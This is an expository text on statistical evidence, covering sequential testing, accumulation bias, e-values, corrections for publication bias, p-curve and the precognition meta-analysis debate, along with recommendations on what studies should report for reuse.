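Reviewers who test again after each new study also raise their false-positive rate. Suppose a treatment does nothing and a reviewer tests the pooled result at the 5% level after each of several equally large studies. The chance that at least one of these tests is significant is about 8% after two studies, 13% after four, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty (Peter Armitage and colleagues, 1969), and it approaches 100% as the studies continue.

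Ter Schure and Grünwald (2019) show in *Accumulation Bias in Meta-Analysis* that testing only once does not remove the problem. They define accumulation bias as the distortion that arises when earlier results affect whether a further study, or a meta-analysis, takes place. In their "gold rush" scenario, a significant benefit always leads to another study and a significant harm never does. A non-significant result leads to another study 10% of the time after the first study and 2% of the time after a later one.

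If the treatment does nothing, 2.5% of first studies will show a significant benefit by chance, and all of these lead to a second study. Another 9.5% of first studies are not significant but also lead to a second one. About a fifth of the series that continue therefore began with a false positive, which stays in every later meta-analysis of that series.

| Studies in the series | Tested after every study: significant at least once | Gold rush: significant in a single test at this size |
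|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 4 | 13% | 40% |
| 5 | 14% | 53% |

Ter Schure and Grünwald chose extreme values to make the effect visible. Long series are also very rare in this scenario if the treatment does nothing. Of 10,000 treatments with no effect, about 1,200 would get a second study, 53 a third and 2 a fourth. If the treatments instead had an effect of 0.15 and every study had the 32% power of the running example, about 440 would get a fourth study.

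Unlike publication bias, accumulation bias can occur even when no results are missing. Each study is an unbiased sample, given that it was run, but earlier results affect which series of studies grow. The bias can also be downward. Ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* that researchers often run a third trial because two earlier ones disagreed. If the treatment works, one of those two trials was a false negative, so the pooled estimate will tend to be too low.

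Reviewers could correct a p-value for this process only if they knew the rule researchers followed. Ter Schure and Grünwald argue that nobody can fully know it, since it involves funders, ethics committees and changes in scientific fashion. To avoid the bias altogether, researchers would have to plan new trials without looking at old ones, which would waste money and expose patients to treatments whose effects earlier trials had settled.

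For likelihood ratios and Bayes factors, the unknown rule cancels. The probability of the results together with the decisions to continue is

p(results | H1) × p(decisions | results)

under H1, and the same expression with H0 in place of H1 under H0. Funders and researchers react to results, because they can't see the true effect. The second term is therefore the same under both hypotheses and drops out when we divide. A reader who has all four teams' results can ignore the reasons why the fourth team ran its study. (The term does not cancel if the decisions depended on results that the reader never sees.)

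### How often a Bayes factor misleads

Because of this cancellation, a Bayesian reader needn't correct for the stopping rule. Frequentists worry about how often a determined researcher could mislead that reader, which the cancellation does not show. When H0 is a point null, such as an effect of exactly zero, there is a simple limit on how often this can happen.

If H0 is true, each possible result x occurs with probability p(x | H0) and gives a Bayes factor of p(x | H1) / p(x | H0). The average Bayes factor is therefore

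Σ p(x | H0) × p(x | H1) / p(x | H0) = Σ p(x | H1) = 1

because the probabilities of all possible results under H1 add up to 1. A Bayes factor can't be negative, so it can reach 20 at most 5% of the time. If it did so more often, those cases alone would push the average above 1.

The limit also holds for a researcher who checks after every observation and stops as soon as the Bayes factor reaches 20. Each sequence of data that first reaches 20 is at least 20 times as probable under H1 as under H0. No two of these sequences can happen together, so their probabilities add up to at most 1 under H1 and at most 1/20 under H0. If H0 is true, the chance that the Bayes factor ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%, however long the research continues. Jean Ville proved a general version of this in 1939.

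The proof requires researchers to fix H1, including its effect prior, before they see the data. Otherwise the protection fails, because a researcher can keep collecting data until the estimate is 3 standard errors from zero, which will eventually happen even if the true effect is zero, and then report that the data are 90 times as probable under the best-fitting effect as under H0. If the prior had been fixed in advance and the researcher reached that point after 10,000 observations, Jeffreys's approximation would give a Bayes factor of about 1.1 to 1 in favour of H0. The penalty for a wide prior, which produces Lindley's paradox, also protects against stopping only when the estimate looks extreme.

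Readers who estimate the effect without giving special weight to zero are less protected. With a flat prior, a 95% credible interval is the same as a 95% confidence interval, so a researcher can keep collecting data until the interval excludes zero. A proper prior that spreads its weight smoothly only delays this. A Bayesian can answer that such a reader has given an effect of exactly zero no probability, and that if true effects follow the reader's prior, 95% of the intervals will contain the true effect whatever the stopping rule. That will satisfy someone who trusts the prior, but it doesn't guarantee 95% coverage at any particular effect size.

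### Betting against the null hypothesis

The proof that the average is 1 uses nothing specific to Bayesian statistics, and statisticians have built on it to define a more general measure, the e-value. An e-value is any non-negative measure of evidence against H0 whose average is at most 1 when H0 is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of ten years of statistical reform, calls the theory of e-values the most technically novel development of that period.

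An e-value can be interpreted as the money held by a bettor who started with $1. Suppose the bettor suspects that the coin lands heads 75% of the time. Each head multiplies the bettor's money by 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5, and each tail multiplies it by 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. After HHHHHT the bettor has 1.5⁵ × 0.5, or $3.80, which is the likelihood ratio from before. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is 1, so bettors expect no profit no matter how they decide when to stop. Turning $1 into $20 is therefore a reason to doubt that the coin is fair.

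After each study, the bettor can use the results so far to design the next bet and stake all the money on it, as long as the bet is fair under H0. Each study multiplies the money by its e-value, and the product of the e-values remains a valid e-value whenever the research stops. If the e-values are likelihood ratios, rejecting H0 once their product reaches 1 / alpha is Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s without its lower limit for accepting H0. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that the methods drug companies already use to change a trial midway are formally equivalent to tests of this kind.

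Researchers can calculate an e-value without a plausible alternative hypothesis. Chugg and colleagues give the example of using the program zip to compress a list of supposedly random coin flips. Fair flips take one bit each to store, and no code can shorten them by much except by luck. If zip stored 100 flips in 90 bits, the e-value against fairness would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This is strong evidence that the flips were not random, but nobody would conclude that zip had generated them. A reader therefore can't always multiply prior odds by an e-value, because there may be no plausible H1 to assign odds to.

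A small e-value also does not necessarily support H0. Even if H0 is false, a bettor who never risks any money ends with an e-value of exactly 1, and one who bets on the wrong alternative can end with an e-value of 0.

Researchers can convert p-values into e-values, but the conversion loses evidence. One family of conversions is ξ × p^(ξ − 1), with ξ between 0 and 1. Sellke and colleagues used the same curves to find the largest Bayes factor that a p-value could justify, but here the researcher must choose ξ before seeing p. With ξ at one half, each of the four teams' p-values becomes an e-value of 1.37, and their product is 3.5, which is much weaker evidence than the estimates themselves provide.

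### Planned and prompted studies compared

Chugg and colleagues compare the four measures on 21 criteria from different schools of statistics. Several criteria concern combining independent studies, and the table shows how each measure does.

| Measure | Studies planned in advance | Studies prompted by earlier results | Same answer as analysing all the data together |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-value | Yes | No | No |
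| Likelihood ratio between two exact hypotheses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bayes factor, prior fixed in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bayes factor, default prior that depends on the design | Partly | No | No |
| Separate e-values, multiplied | Yes | Yes | Not in general |

When earlier results decide whether studies stop or continue, Bayes factors with a prior fixed in advance can be multiplied across studies only if each one uses the posterior from the earlier studies as its prior. They keep their meaning for a reader who accepts the original prior, but they do not in general limit false alarms. The 5% limit on false alarms holds when H0 is a point null, and can fail when H0 leaves some other quantity unknown.

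Default priors cause trouble when a formal rule derives them from the design of the experiment, as Jeffreys's best-known rule does for the coin. Under the six-flip plan, the rule gives a prior proportional to 1 / √(θ(1 − θ)), and the Bayes factor for a biased coin is 1.3. Under the flip-until-tail plan, the prior is proportional to 1 / (√θ × (1 − θ)), which puts infinite total weight on coins that almost always land heads, so the Bayes factor has no definite value.

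Hoijtink's rule sets the prior's width from the standard error, which gives a width of 1.9 for one team's study and 0.95 for all four studies together. If the four studies were planned from the start, a reviewer could use 0.95 throughout. If the decision to run each study depended on the results of the last, nobody could have known which width to use for the first, and its correct prior would change with every study that followed. Default priors with a fixed width, such as the Cauchy prior with a scale of 0.707, avoid this problem.

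E-values avoid this problem because each team can use any fair bet on its own data, and the product of the e-values is valid whatever prompted the next study. They are also easier to combine when studies overlap, because the average of several e-values is always an e-value, however the studies depend on each other. For the two experiments on great apes, which shared most of their animals, the Bayes factors of 1.15 and 6.9 average about 4.

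### The product as an e-value

With an effect prior of standard deviation 0.5, the four teams' separate Bayes factors multiply to 0.11, while the Bayes factor for a common effect is 8.6. Both numbers are valid e-values, because each has an average of 1 if the effect is zero in every study. They correspond to bettors who learn at different rates:

| After study | Bettor who starts afresh each time | Bettor who learns from earlier studies |
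|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.58 | $0.58 |
| 2 | $0.33 | $1.27 |
| 3 | $0.19 | $3.21 |
| 4 | $0.11 | $8.57 |

If the treatment does nothing, each bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If it works, the second bettor is much more likely to reach $20.

As an e-value, 0.11 means only that betting this way produced no evidence against H0. A reader can therefore treat a large product of published Bayes factors as evidence against H0, but should not update towards H0 when the product is small.

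### What the guarantee costs

Protection against every possible stopping rule makes evidence harder to obtain. With a normal prior of standard deviation 0.2, the Bayes factor for four pooled studies reaches 20 only if z is at least 3.06, compared with 1.96 for a conventional test. The four teams' pooled z is 3, which gives a p-value of 0.003 but a Bayes factor of 16.8, just short of 20. If the true effect is 0.15, the chance of reaching 20 at some point during the four studies is about 52%, compared with 85% power for a single planned test. The researchers would need seven or eight studies to raise that chance to 85%, but they are free to add studies and could stop sooner if the early results were strong.

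Part of the loss arises because the bound is so general. *Improved E-Value Thresholds with Applications to Multiple and Sequential Testing* (2026) describes results that roughly halve the required e-value for small alphas, if researchers can assume that the e-value's distribution has a simple shape, such as a single peak. A better choice of H1 also reduces the loss. If the teams had said in advance that H1 allowed only benefits, their Bayes factor would have been 33.

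In *ALL-IN meta-analysis*, Ter Schure and Grünwald (2021) proposed a meta-analysis that reviewers can update at any time, even with interim data from unfinished trials, without fixing the number of trials or patients in advance. Researchers first used it during the COVID-19 pandemic, to test whether the BCG tuberculosis vaccine also protected health workers from coronavirus infection. By the end of 2020, before any trial had finished, interim data from two trials were enough to conclude that the vaccine had no clinically relevant benefit.

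Ter Schure and colleagues report a later analysis of seven of the trials. The rate of infection with the vaccine was 0.98 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.27. That interval extends about 3 standard errors on each side of the estimate, while a conventional interval extends about 2 and would run from 0.83 to 1.16. Five of the seven trials had stopped recruiting early, possibly in part because of disappointing results. The wider interval is valid whether or not those results played a role.

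Intervals widened to allow for studies that depend on earlier results are sometimes unnecessary. During the 2022 mpox outbreak, researchers launched five trials of the drug tecovirimat under a shared protocol, each independently of the others' results. The outbreak ended and further trials were unlikely. Ter Schure and colleagues consider conventional intervals valid for these trials and wider ones wasteful.

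The 5% limit also applies to all lines of research taken together, including those that ended after one study. Among the few that grow to four or more studies, the share of false alarms can be higher. A reviewer who sees only long series may want a guarantee for those series alone, and ter Schure and Grünwald show that this requires prior odds. The reviewer has to assume what proportion of first studies concern real effects, then set a threshold for the posterior odds.

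The guarantee applies only to the exact null hypothesis the e-values test. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) warns that this null is rarely identical across studies, because populations and outcomes change. The hardest case is heterogeneity, such as when the average effect is zero but the true effects vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.2. Even if the reviewer calculates the common-effect Bayes factor for four such studies only once, it will reach 20 about 17% of the time, which is a false alarm for a reader who wants to know about the average.

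A random-effects Bayes factor tests the average effect, but it needs a prior for the heterogeneity. Its expected value under H0 is 1 only if we average over that prior. To be an e-value, it would need an expected value of at most 1 for every amount of heterogeneity, including amounts that are improbable under the prior. Numerical checks suggest that a uniform prior on the variance of the true effects may meet this condition, and that two other vague priors violate it slightly. The prior based on meta-analyses in *Psychological Bulletin* violates it by more, because it gives most of its probability to low heterogeneity. When the true effects vary a lot, the Bayes factor then treats some of that variation as evidence for an average effect.

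## Unpublished and selectively reported results

A reader who has every result can ignore why researchers ran each study, but few readers have every result. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project* (Etz and Vandekerckhove, 2016) cites a 1959 survey by T. D. Sterling of four psychology journals, in which 95 to 99% of the studies that tested for significance had rejected their null hypothesis. Even if every effect had been real, studies with 50% power would have rejected the null only half the time, so many results must have gone unpublished. Selective reporting, in which researchers or journals publish or omit a result depending on how it came out, makes p-values look more impressive than they should. Some advocates of likelihoods think likelihoods are largely immune to this problem.

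### The claim that likelihoods cannot be gamed

In *Switching From Reporting p-values to Reporting Likelihood Functions*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes reporting likelihood functions instead of p-values as a partial remedy for the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings fail when another team repeats the study. A related essay, *Likelihoods not p-values*, makes a stronger claim, that likelihood functions "can't be gamed unless you're falsifying or omitting data".

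The essay rests this on a theorem called conservation of expected evidence. For a hypothesis H and a possible result E, the rules of probability require that

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

A reader's belief before a study must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after it, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Suppose a laboratory tests a treatment with a standard error of 0.10 and a one-sided alpha of 5%, and a reader thinks an effect of 0.20 and no effect are equally likely. The result has a 64% chance of being significant if the effect is real and a 5% chance if it isn't, or 34% overall. A significant result would raise the reader's belief in the effect to 93%, and a non-significant one would lower it to 28%. The weighted average, 0.34 × 93% + 0.66 × 28%, is 50%. The same holds for any experimental design, so a researcher can't plan a study that will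 raise the reader's belief on average.

The theorem limits only the average, so a researcher who stops at a favourable moment can still sometimes get a high likelihood ratio for a false hypothesis.

Now suppose the laboratory publishes only significant results, and the reader has never heard of the laboratory. The reader's belief rises from 50% to 93% in the 34% of cases where the result is published and stays at 50% in the other 66%, so it averages about 65% after the study. Nobody has falsified a number, yet anyone who knew the publication policy could have predicted the average increase. The theorem still holds for a reader who counts the absence of a publication as a possible outcome. If that reader knows that the laboratory ran the test and would have published a significant result, their belief drops to 28% when nothing appears.

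The guarantee therefore applies to readers who see all the data or know how the data were selected. The essay's exception for omitted data is large, and data can be omitted without dishonesty, since a journal may reject a dull result or a team may never write it up. Omission also happens within studies. A team that measures 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless treatment, each with a standard error of 0.10, will get a best estimate of about 0.19 on average. If it reports only that outcome, the likelihood ratio for an effect of 0.20 over no effect is 5.7.

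### A hundred laboratories

Suppose 100 laboratories test a treatment that has no effect, each with a standard error of 0.10 and a one-sided test at 5%. About five get a significant result by chance, and only those five publish. A z-value must exceed 1.645 to be significant, and those that do under a true null average about 2.06. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume all five papers report an estimate of 0.206.

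Each estimate is about 8.4 times as probable if the effect is 0.20 as if it is zero. Multiplying the five ratios, which is valid for independent studies and two exact hypotheses, gives a combined ratio of 41,000 to 1 in favor of an effect that doesn't exist. Stouffer's method gives a one-sided p-value of 0.000002.

A reader who knows that only significant results appear in print can correct both numbers. Given publication, the probability of an estimate is its ordinary probability divided by the probability that the study would be published at all. That is 0.05 if the effect is zero and 0.64 if it is 0.20. Each likelihood ratio becomes

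8.4 × 0.05 / 0.64 ≈ 0.66

and the five together give about 0.12, or 8 to 1 for the null. The direction reverses because an effect of 0.20 would have produced published estimates averaging about 0.26. An average of 0.206 is too low for that, and is what a useless treatment produces after this filter.

The p-values need a similar correction. If the null hypothesis is true, significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so multiplying each by 20 spreads them evenly between 0 and 1 again. The reader can then combine them in the usual way.

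| Summary of the five papers | At face value | Corrected for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Combined one-sided p-value | 0.000002 | 0.50 (Fisher's method) |
| Best-fitting effect | 0.21 | 0 |
| Likelihood ratio, 0.20 against zero | 41,000 | 0.12 |

When results are selectively published, neither p-values nor Bayes factors can be taken at face value. Modelling the selection corrects both, but knowing how many studies are missing would help far more. Each unpublished non-significant result multiplies the odds for an effect of 0.20 by 0.38, so a reader who knew that the other 95 laboratories had found non-significant results would reach odds of roughly 10³⁵ to 1 for the null.

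The filter in this example produces neither of the signs of trouble that *Likelihoods not p-values* suggests likelihood functions would expose: contradictory studies whose functions peak in different places, or a set of studies that no single hypothesis fits well. It removes every estimate below 0.16, so in a more realistic version of the example the published estimates would cluster with a standard deviation of about 0.04 instead of 0.10, and an effect of 0.20 would fit them all very well. The warning sign is that they agree too closely, since five unselected estimates would agree that well only about 3% of the time.

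### Selection models

Dividing by the probability of publication is the simplest case of a selection model. In general, a weight w(x) describes how readily a result x gets into print, and the probability of a published result is

p(x | d, published) = p(x | d) × w(x) / ∫ p(x′ | d) × w(x′) dx′

Taking papers at face value means assuming that w is the same for every result. In the example, w was 1 for significant results and 0 for the rest.

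Under that strict filter, the word "significant" is no longer evidence, because every published result is significant. Suppose H1 is an effect that a study had 50% power to detect. Without the filter, a significant result gives a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of H1, and a p-value of exactly 0.05 gives 6.8. With the filter, dividing 6.8 by 10 gives 0.68, which slightly favours no effect. In a one-sided test, a result that only just reaches significance favours zero over every positive effect.

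Nobody knows w. Suppose the reader of the five papers assumes that non-significant results have a 10% chance of publication instead of none. The corrected likelihood ratio then favors the effect by about 19 to 1, whereas before it favored the null by 8 to 1. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) repeats the advice of McShane and colleagues that reviewers should use selection models to see how the conclusion changes under different forms and degrees of bias, rather than rely on them for a single adjusted estimate.

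The four teams' estimates of 0.15 can't have passed a strict filter on significance, since none of them is significant. But they could have passed a filter on direction. If researchers studying this treatment publish only estimates above zero, each team's likelihood ratio for an effect of 0.20 falls from 2.72 to 1.39, and the combined ratio for the four teams falls from 55 to 3.7.

### Seventy-two studies and their replications

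The Reproducibility Project: Psychology repeated 100 studies from leading journals and published every replication regardless of the result. It counted 39% as successes. Etz and Vandekerckhove compared the evidence in 72 of the original studies with the evidence in their replications. They left out the others because their correction for publication bias handles only certain simple tests. For H1, they used a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1.

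Since they didn't know w, they averaged over four versions of it:

- Journals publish all results equally readily.
- Journals never publish non-significant results.
- Journals publish non-significant results at some constant lower rate.
- The chance of publication falls off exponentially as p rises above 0.05, so near misses often get through.

For each version, they calculated the probability of the published result under H1 and under H0. The corrected Bayes factor is the weighted average of the four probabilities under H1 divided by the weighted average of the four under H0.

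| Evidence | Studies with a Bayes factor of at least 10 for an effect |
|---|---|
| Originals at face value | 31 of 72 (43%) |
| Originals corrected for selection | 19 of 72 (26%) |
| Replications | 15 of 72 (21%) |

At face value, the original studies look about twice as convincing as the replications, but correcting for publication bias removes most of the gap. Etz and Vandekerckhove conclude that small samples and publication bias can explain the disappointing replications without hidden differences between the original experiments and the new ones. They count 75% of the pairs as consistent. That figure makes the literature look better than it is, because in 46 of the 54 consistent pairs neither study provided strong evidence. When only one study in a pair provided strong evidence, it always had the larger sample.

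None of the 72 replications strongly favoured the null, partly because of the prior. With a prior of this width, a study needs about 100 observations to reach 10 to 1 for the null, even if its estimate is exactly zero. In a separate analysis, Etz calculated replication Bayes factors, and about 20% of them strongly favoured the null. The joint paper avoided replication Bayes factors because they use the original estimates without correcting for selection, which inflates those estimates.

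### Using the size of the studies

When studies differ in size, selection also makes published estimates larger, on average, where standard errors are larger. Under a true null with the strict one-sided filter, published estimates average 2.06 standard errors. That is about 0.21 for studies with a standard error of 0.10 and about 0.10 for those with a standard error of 0.05. A straight line through these averages reaches zero where the standard error is zero.

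The precision-effect test, PET, fits such a line to the published estimates and takes its value at a standard error of zero as the corrected effect. If the effect is real, very precise studies reach significance without selective reporting, so the line should flatten as the standard error approaches zero. A variant called PEESE uses the squared standard error to allow for this. Both methods need studies of different sizes, so they would not help with the hundred laboratories. They can also misclassify a real difference between small and large studies as bias, for instance if small trials recruit sicker patients who benefit more.

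Selection models and regressions on study size often disagree, and robust Bayesian meta-analysis averages over both. It extends the method that Gronau and colleagues recommend, which weighs four hypotheses about whether the average effect is zero and whether the effects vary. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (2022) lists the eight models of bias that the extended method adds, which are six weight functions with steps at different p-values, plus PET and PEESE. Combining the four hypotheses with these eight models and a "no bias" option gives 4 × 9 = 36 models.

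The 36 models gain and lose weight as the four hypotheses did, and a reviewer can also add up the weights of the models that include publication bias. *Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part II* (2025), a guide to doing this in a free statistics program, shows the evidence for publication bias in the same results table as the evidence for the effect. According to *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research*, averaging reduces the error of both kinds of correction. *Quantifying Evidential Rigor in Meta-Analytic Corpora* (2026) applies one standard set of models to many meta-analyses, on the grounds that custom models would make the results hard to compare. The answer still depends on whether at least one of the 36 models is close to the real selection process.

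### P-curve

In 2014 Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons proposed p-curve, a method that discards all non-significant results and so avoids guessing how often they go unpublished. If none of the remaining studies concerns a real effect, their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. If some effects are real, very small p-values should be more common. The test multiplies each p-value by 20 and combines the results, as in the corrected column for the hundred laboratories.

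The 2014 version of p-curve combined the studies' results by Fisher's method. In 2015 its inventors switched to Stouffer's method, so that one extreme result would have less influence, and added a "half p-curve" that uses only p-values below 0.025. They meant the half curve to catch researchers who keep reanalysing their data until p is well below 0.05. A set of studies passes the test if the half curve is significant at 5%, or if the half and full curves are both significant at 10%.

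Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, advise researchers to stop using the method. They give several mathematical reasons:

- Results close to the threshold have too much influence. Three studies with z-values of 4, 3.4 and 1.964 pass the 2015 test with p = 0.048. If the third team rounds its z to 1.96, p rises to 0.198.
- Stronger evidence can produce a weaker verdict. A study whose p-value falls from just above 0.025 to just below it enters the half curve as the weakest possible result, and can cancel everything else there.
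- The version with Stouffer's method is "inadmissible", which means that some other test is at least as powerful in every situation and more powerful in some.
- The accompanying estimate of average power can be wrong however many studies go into it. In their example the true average is 66% and the estimate settles at 87%.

Morey and Davis-Stober also object to the conclusions that researchers draw from p-curves. As with Fisher's method in general, rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that at least one study has a real effect. Yet researchers treat a passing p-curve as proof that a whole literature is sound. In the 186 papers that Morey and Davis-Stober reviewed, 84% of the p-curves passed.

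Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, accepts that the method has these properties but argues that they seldom matter. He simulated sets of about ten studies and lowered every p-value by 0.001. The verdict moved in the wrong direction in at most 2.8% of the sets. Adding a study with p = 0.04988 reduced the test's power by no more than about five percentage points. The p-curve software also shows users how the results change when they drop the most extreme ones. He traces the error in the power estimate to a few studies with power near 100%. In his simulations without such studies, the estimate was off by about one percentage point.

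His simulations address the objection about frequency fairly well, at least for sets like those he simulated. They are less reassuring about the power estimate. Replication Index's *Is z-curve just another p-curve* (2026) reports that p-curve predicted that 91% of the studies in the Reproducibility Project would replicate, but only 36% did. The blog promotes a rival method, and some replications may have failed for other reasons, but that is a very large error on real data. Even if p-curve worked perfectly, it would only test the hypothesis that none of the studies has a real effect, and would not give readers a likelihood ratio to multiply their prior odds by.

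### Ninety experiments on precognition

Daryl Bem's 2011 experiments on precognition prompted many attempts to repeat them. *Feeling the future* (2015), a meta-analysis by Bem and three co-authors, combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories. The average effect was 0.09 standard deviations, with a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and a Bayes factor of 1.4 × 10⁹ in favour of precognition. A revised version (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) raised the Bayes factor to 5.1 × 10⁹. Excluding Bem's own experiments and 11 others that were not designed as replications left 69 experiments, with an average effect of 0.06 and a Bayes factor of 3,853.

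Both statistics are overwhelming, but they compare precognition only with a null hypothesis under which every experiment was unbiased. A sceptical reader will also consider a third hypothesis, that precognition does not exist and selective reporting produced the average of 0.09. Suppose the reader gives precognition a probability of one in a million and bias of this size one in a hundred. If the two explanations predict the results about equally well, the data raise both by the same factor, and bias remains 10,000 times as probable as precognition, even though the evidence against an unbiased null is a billion to one.

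Bem and colleagues looked for bias in nine ways and concluded that eight showed no serious problem. One of the eight was the fail-safe number, which they used to estimate that 544 missing studies would be needed to make the effect trivial. In *Bem is Back*, a sceptic's review of an earlier draft, Wagenmakers (2014) dismisses such numbers because researchers who analyse their data flexibly can get significant results from a true null without hiding any studies. The ninth check, PET, gave a corrected effect of 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.05.

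Their p-curve analysis gives their defence mixed support. The full curve passed the test for evidential value (p = 0.024), the half curve was inconclusive, and the estimated true effect was 0.20, more than twice the average of all 90 experiments. They argue that including non-significant studies lowers the average. But p-curve estimates the effect behind the significant results, and if effects vary, significant results will tend to come from the larger ones. If the true effect were 0.20, an experiment with 100 participants would be significant about half the time, but only 17 of the 90 were.

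Wagenmakers suspected that the paper had multiplied separate Bayes factors. The published versions use Rouder and Morey's meta-analytic formula, so that objection does not apply to them. But the formula assumes that all the experiments share one effect, while the paper attributes about 41% of the variation between results to real differences. When the paper allows for such differences, its Bayesian estimate of the effect is 0.08, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.15. An estimate that uncertain could favour precognition by at most a few tens to one, even before any correction for selection.

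He also objected that many of the experiments predated 2011 and came from believers in precognition. He listed 17 published replications from after 2011, several by sceptics. The average effect across these 17, weighted by sample size, is almost exactly zero, with a standard error of about 0.02. Bem and colleagues count 39 replications since 2011 and find an average of 0.05, so the dispute is partly about which experiments to include.

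Most of the participants in the sceptic's list come from the seven memory experiments by Galak and colleagues. The researchers set minimum sample sizes in advance, did not look at any results until each experiment had ended, and reported all seven. The combined data favoured no effect by about 70 to 1. Galak and colleagues then combined all 19 known experiments of this type. The average effect size was 0.29 in Bem's two experiments and 0.02 in everyone else's, and whether Bem had run the experiment was the only characteristic that made a significant difference.

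Bem's side replies that 87% of the sessions took place online without supervision, and that the effect for this type of experiment rises to 0.06 when those sessions are excluded. Galak and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. In one online group, participants practised the words before the memory test, in the normal order, and 68 of 69 recalled more of the practised words. Online participants were evidently paying enough attention for practice to improve their recall when it came before the test.

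*Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* includes a robust Bayesian meta-analysis of precognition data. The evidence for an effect was overwhelming without adjustment for publication bias, but the Bayes factor fell to around 1 or lower after averaging over the 36 models. The corrected result removes the reason to believe in precognition, though it does not show that precognition is absent. Wagenmakers proposed running a single experiment, with its analysis fixed in advance, until the Bayes factor for precognition reached 20.

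### Would dropping the threshold help?

*Likelihoods not p-values* also argues that likelihoods would reduce publication bias at its source. Without a significance threshold of 0.05, a study that favours an effect by 19 to 1 and a study that counts against it by 19 to 1 are equally strong evidence, and a journal has no obvious reason to prefer the first. This argument has some merit. If one of the hundred laboratories has an estimate of exactly zero, it can now report only that its result was not significant. With likelihoods, it could report that the data favour zero over an effect of 0.20 by more than 7 to 1, which sounds much more like a finding.

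But editors and researchers can set a publication threshold on any statistic. If the hundred laboratories publish only likelihood ratios of at least 3 for an effect of 0.20, about six will publish, and their combined ratio will be roughly 130,000 to 1 in favor of an effect that does not exist. That is worse than the 41,000 to 1 from the p-value threshold, because a ratio of 3 is slightly easier to reach than that threshold.

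Removing every threshold would still leave a preference for results that favour the treatment. If the laboratories publish only estimates above zero, about 50 will publish, and their estimates will average 0.08. This is less distorted than 0.21, and a reader would correctly reject an effect as large as 0.20. But the same reader would find that the data favour an effect of 0.08 over zero by about 8 million to 1, because adding studies makes the estimate look more precise without reducing the bias.

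To discourage selection, parapsychology's professional association has encouraged researchers since 1976 to submit and publish experiments whatever their outcome. Bem and colleagues found the same average effect in peer-reviewed and other replications. This suggests that journals were not the main source of selection, but it is weak evidence about the choices researchers make before they write anything up. The Reproducibility Project addressed both problems by having its teams register their analyses in advance and by publishing all the results. Its replications therefore needed no correction for selection, even though the project used p < 0.05 as one of its criteria for success.

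## What a study should report so that others can reuse it

Readers need certain numbers from each study to correct for selective reporting, allow for effects that vary, or replace one effect prior with another. The four teams could have published the same result in many ways. The table shows what a reader with four matching reports can calculate about an effect of 0.20 compared with no effect.

| Each team reports | Combined likelihood ratio, 0.20 against zero |
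|---|---|
| "Not significant" and the study's power | 15 to 1 for zero |
| Exact p-value, nothing else | Cannot be calculated |
| P-value and sample size, no direction | 3.4 to 1 for 0.20 |
| P-value, sample size and direction | 55 to 1 for 0.20 |
| Bayes factor, its prior, sample size and direction | 55 to 1 for 0.20 |
| Estimate and standard error | 55 to 1 for 0.20 |
| Likelihood function or raw data | 55 to 1 for 0.20 |

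The lower rows differ in how much work they leave to the reader and how well they work with awkward data. With the raw data, a reader can also try a different model or look for errors.

A study should report the direction of its estimate. Without the direction, a reader knows only that each estimate was either 0.15 or −0.15. The two are equally probable if the effect is zero, but −0.15 is very improbable if the effect is 0.20. Each likelihood ratio therefore falls by half, from 2.72 to 1.36, and the product of the four is 3.4 instead of 55.

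### Working back to the test statistic

A p-value and a default Bayes factor are two encodings of the same test statistic, and a reader can decode either one with the same extra information. For a two-sided p-value, the reader looks up the z-value that corresponds to it. For a Bayes factor with a normal prior around zero, the reader solves the formula for z:

z² = 2 × (1 + s²/τ²) × ln( BF10 × √(1 + τ²/s²) )

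Here s is the standard error and τ is the prior's standard deviation. Neither calculation gives the sign of z, so the report has to state the direction of the effect.

Nikolakopoulos and colleagues give an exact version for t-tests with a g-prior, a normal prior whose width depends on a chosen number g:

2 ln BF10 = (n − 2) ln(1 + g) − (n − 1) ln( 1 + g / (1 + t²/(n − 2)) )

If a trial with 65 participants had a Bayes factor of 2.9 with g = 65, its t-value must have been 2.58 or −2.58. With a Cauchy prior, t can still be recovered, but a computer has to find it by trial and error.

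Without the sample size, a Bayes factor is as ambiguous as a p-value. In a test of one group's average with the unit-information prior, a Bayes factor of 3 could come from 50 participants and an estimate of 0.35 standard deviations, or from 5,000 participants and an estimate of 0.05.

### Three levels of information

Reviewers often find that different studies report different amounts. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues define three levels, each of which starts from a test statistic, a two-sided p-value or a Bayes factor:

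- **Detailed:** the report also gives the direction and the size of each group.
- **Partial:** it gives the direction, but only the total sample size.
- **Limited:** it gives the total sample size and no direction.

To see how much each loss matters, they simulated data sets of 1,000 participants with true effects between 0 and 0.3, and split each into two, five or ten studies. They tried to reconstruct the Bayes factor for the full data from the separate reports. Detailed and partial information both worked well. Limited information worked surprisingly well for two studies of a real effect, but with more studies it increasingly overstated the evidence for an effect. When there was no effect, it consistently understated the evidence for the null.

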